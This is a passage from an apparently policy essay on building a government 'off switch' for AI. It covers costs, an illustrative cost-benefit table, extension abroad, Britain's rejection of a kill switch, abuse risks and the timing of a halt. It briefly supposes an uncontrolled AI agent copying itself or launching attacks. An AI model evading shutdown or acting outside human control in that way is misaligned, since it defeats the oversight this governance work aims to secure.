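At $300,000 a person, the 115 staff would cost about $35 million a year. Companies would probably spend more than that on inventories and on isolating their shutdown controls, but they need to do most of this work anyway to avoid another incident like OpenAI's in July.

The full version would take at least a year, because the law and the duty desk would take that long to set up. A rough version might be ready in six months, using borrowed staff and written promises from companies instead of the law. The safety policies that METR compared could include a promise to stop for 72 hours whenever the desk's staff ask. A company in a close race might break that promise, so the law would still matter.

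This switch would not reach foreign developers, models that anyone can download, or an agent running at a small, unlisted site. Open models would catch up in three to eight months, which is long enough to deal with an emergency and begin negotiations but far too short for a moratorium.

The easiest extension is to American companies' data centres abroad, since the same firms run them, although the host governments may object. Officials could then add smaller American sites as the register improves, followed by allies that host or make many chips. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects some allies to join even a largely unilateral American effort. China is the hardest and most important addition. The United States and China could begin by completely shutting down some of their largest sites, and postpone a selective halt until verification improves.

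Work on the later extensions has to start at the same time as work on the first. If engineers began developing verification equipment only after allies had joined, a joint halt with China might have to rely on only seals and meters for several years.

Restarting also gets harder as more countries join. A domestic regulator can examine a company's evidence that its next model is safe without revealing the company's methods. Carlsmith points out that an international body would probably have staff from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak to the others' hidden projects. The leading country might then refuse to submit its evidence. Negotiators will need an answer to this before they can promise that a halt will end.

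### Does building early pay?

Building a part early is worthwhile if:

chance of wanting a halt × gain in its chance of success × loss averted > cost of building + chance of misuse × harm from misuse

The numbers below are only illustrative and cover the minimum American switch over five years. The cost of building it includes spending by companies, and "misuse" includes a large halt ordered by mistake.

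| Input | Illustrative value | Building early stops paying if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government wants a halt | 10% | Below 2.5% |
| Gain in the halt's chance of success | 20 percentage points | Below 5 points |
| Loss averted by a successful halt | $1 trillion | Below $250 billion |
| Cost of building | $1 billion | Above $16 billion |
| Chance of serious misuse | 2% | Above 9.5% |
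| Harm from misuse | $200 billion | Above $950 billion |

The expected benefit is $20 billion (10% × 20% × $1 trillion). The expected cost is $5 billion, of which $4 billion comes from misuse and $1 billion from building the switch. The switch is therefore worth building in this example, and would still be if it cost ten times as much to build.

Misuse is the input most likely to change the answer. If the worst misuse would do as much damage as the disaster the switch might prevent, the expected cost rises to $21 billion and exceeds the benefit. Moderate changes to two inputs can also reverse the result. With a 5% chance of wanting a halt and a 5% chance of misuse, the benefit falls to $10 billion and the cost rises to $11 billion.

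Many people who want an off switch are worried about human extinction, and many who oppose one are worried about permanent tyranny. Dollar figures mean little for either outcome. If both are at stake, building costs hardly matter, and the first two inputs should be weighed against the chance of misuse. With inputs of 10% and 20%, the switch reduces the risk of extinction by two percentage points. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction should then support the switch if it adds less than four percentage points to the risk of tyranny.

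Only the risk that the switch adds should count against it. A government determined to abuse AI companies can improvise without a switch, as the order of June 2026 showed, and a law with clear limits might reduce the risk of abuse.

The risk of misuse also differs between parts. A list of phone numbers is very hard to use for oppression. A system that could disable most of the world's AI chips would be much more dangerous in the wrong hands, so only a much larger benefit would justify building it. Designing and testing chip licences carries little risk of misuse, which is why the recommendation in the table is to do that now. Putting the licences into every new chip is a separate decision, though delaying it means more chips will be made without them.

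### Parts that are useful without a halt

Several parts would be worth building even if nobody wanted a halt. Securing model weights protects companies from theft. A chip register helps enforce export controls, and fallbacks for hospitals would help during any long computer failure.

The duty desk would also have plenty to do. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The desk's staff would have to decide which attacks come from criminals using AI and which might come from an AI that nobody controls. Doing this every week would also prepare them for a halt.

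In the illustrative calculation, building the switch would be worth the cost even with no chance of a halt if these other benefits were worth more than $5 billion over five years.

The generator rules and the drafted orders to stop chip production have few uses outside a halt. The orders cost almost nothing, but the rules are more expensive, so the case for them depends much more on how likely a halt is.

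### Britain's doubts about a national switch

In September 2026 the British government rejected a proposal from members of both houses of Parliament for a "last-resort power" to shut down AI. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). The government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a switch would do little to protect people in Britain, who would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligence from the United States.

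American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, so this is a strong objection to a British switch as a way of stopping AI progress, but a much weaker one to an American switch. A British switch could still stop an agent running on servers in Britain, whoever developed it, but not one that attacked British hospitals from abroad.

Kokotajlo's warning is also an argument for stopping superintelligence everywhere. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Burnham to support a bill to ban it, and the government called a ban the wrong approach too (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

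In October the British government proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament has little time to examine it. Smith also warns that regulation can reduce Britain's access to the best models, citing research that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases there compared with the United States. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, further legislation and a consultation with industry have to follow, so the powers won't be ready soon.

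In November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, weak controls on models that companies use internally, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. Less than two weeks later, Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails. The first is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement did not explain how officials would step in, and they could hardly do so against an unwilling company without something like the power the government had rejected in September.

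Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports another criticism, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. If Washington halted the leading American models, British hospitals and businesses would lose them with no say in the decision. Even a country that will never control an off switch therefore has good reason to build fallbacks.

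### Abuse and false reassurance

An off switch gives power to whoever controls it. Carlsmith worries about this much less for domestic regulation than for international control. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise stop a model without owning one. Rival countries have no neutral body that could do this. The task might fall to a single dominant country, or to a joint project that also develops the most powerful AI, and either could become very hard to resist.

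The main safeguard is to keep the power to stop AI separate from the power to use it. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, publishing what they do and setting expiry dates. These safeguards wouldn't stop a government that ignored its own laws. But refusing to build a way to halt AI doesn't avoid the danger, because unrestrained development could also give a few companies or officials enormous power.

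The risk of hijacking depends partly on how the switch is designed. The minimum American switch has no central button. People at each company and data centre check that the order is genuine before carrying it out, so an attacker would have to deceive many of them separately. Relying on people slows the response, perhaps by an hour when an agent is copying itself, but companies can recover much of that time by automating their own shutdowns.

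A switch could also make people careless. Suppose it prevents 30% of the harm from each dangerous incident, but developers feel safer and take risks that cause 50% more incidents. Total harm would rise by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). To prevent this, regulators could refuse to count the switch as a safeguard when they decide whether a model is safe to train or release. They could also publish the results of unannounced drills, including the failures. If the last drill took nine hours, everyone should assume that the next real shutdown will take at least that long.

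### Halting too early or badly

Even some people who want to slow AI down warn that a premature or badly run slowdown could be worse than none. Politicians may be willing to support a halt only once. A country that stops early might use up its lead while models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Chips could also pile up during a halt. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after a two-year halt on training, and a resumed race could move much faster.

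Preparation helps a government time a halt well and carry it out competently. If it still needs 14 months to build its monitoring system, it has to act on early, weak evidence or risk acting too late. Once the system is in place, it can wait for better evidence. It can also decide in advance whether to limit chip production during a halt, so that the halt doesn't end with a huge stock of unused computing power.

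Preparation could encourage an early halt, because officials under pressure tend to use whatever tools are available. Writing the triggers for a halt into law would make that harder. The triggers might turn out to be wrong, so the law should let experts revise them at fixed intervals, but not during a crisis.

A halt can also last too long. Carlsmith notes that delay does harm if safe superintelligence would cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. He puts the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75% and the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would remove both risks, each further year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A rule that kept AI switched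 off until someone had formally proved it safe might therefore do more harm than good.

### The case for being able to stop

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He expects that a large group of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades because they would struggle to stop secret work on better algorithms. If he is right, preparations should first aim to make a halt of a few years work well.

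A country's best choice about whether to race to build superintelligence may depend on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith uses an example to answer the usual objection that rivals will race whatever anyone else does. In it, two competing countries each think the risk of extinction is 50% if they get there first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if neither hurries. A country that expects its rival to race can lower the risk by ten percentage points by racing too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, racing raises the risk by 40 points.

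Visible preparation can change those expectations. An American offer to stop would be more believable if the United States had a law, a list of sites and a record of successful drills. Such preparation would have no effect on a leader who thought the danger was imaginary, and Carlsmith accepts that such leaders may race anyway. He also accepts that further evidence could turn the overall case against the kinds of restraint actually available.

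He disagrees with campaigners who would put nearly all their effort into a ban and give up on making AI systems safe. He wants the extra time mainly for safety research, much of which requires running advanced models on large numbers of chips. An order that switched off every large data centre would stop this work too. Before a halt, officials should therefore choose which safety teams may continue, which models they may use and who will supervise them.
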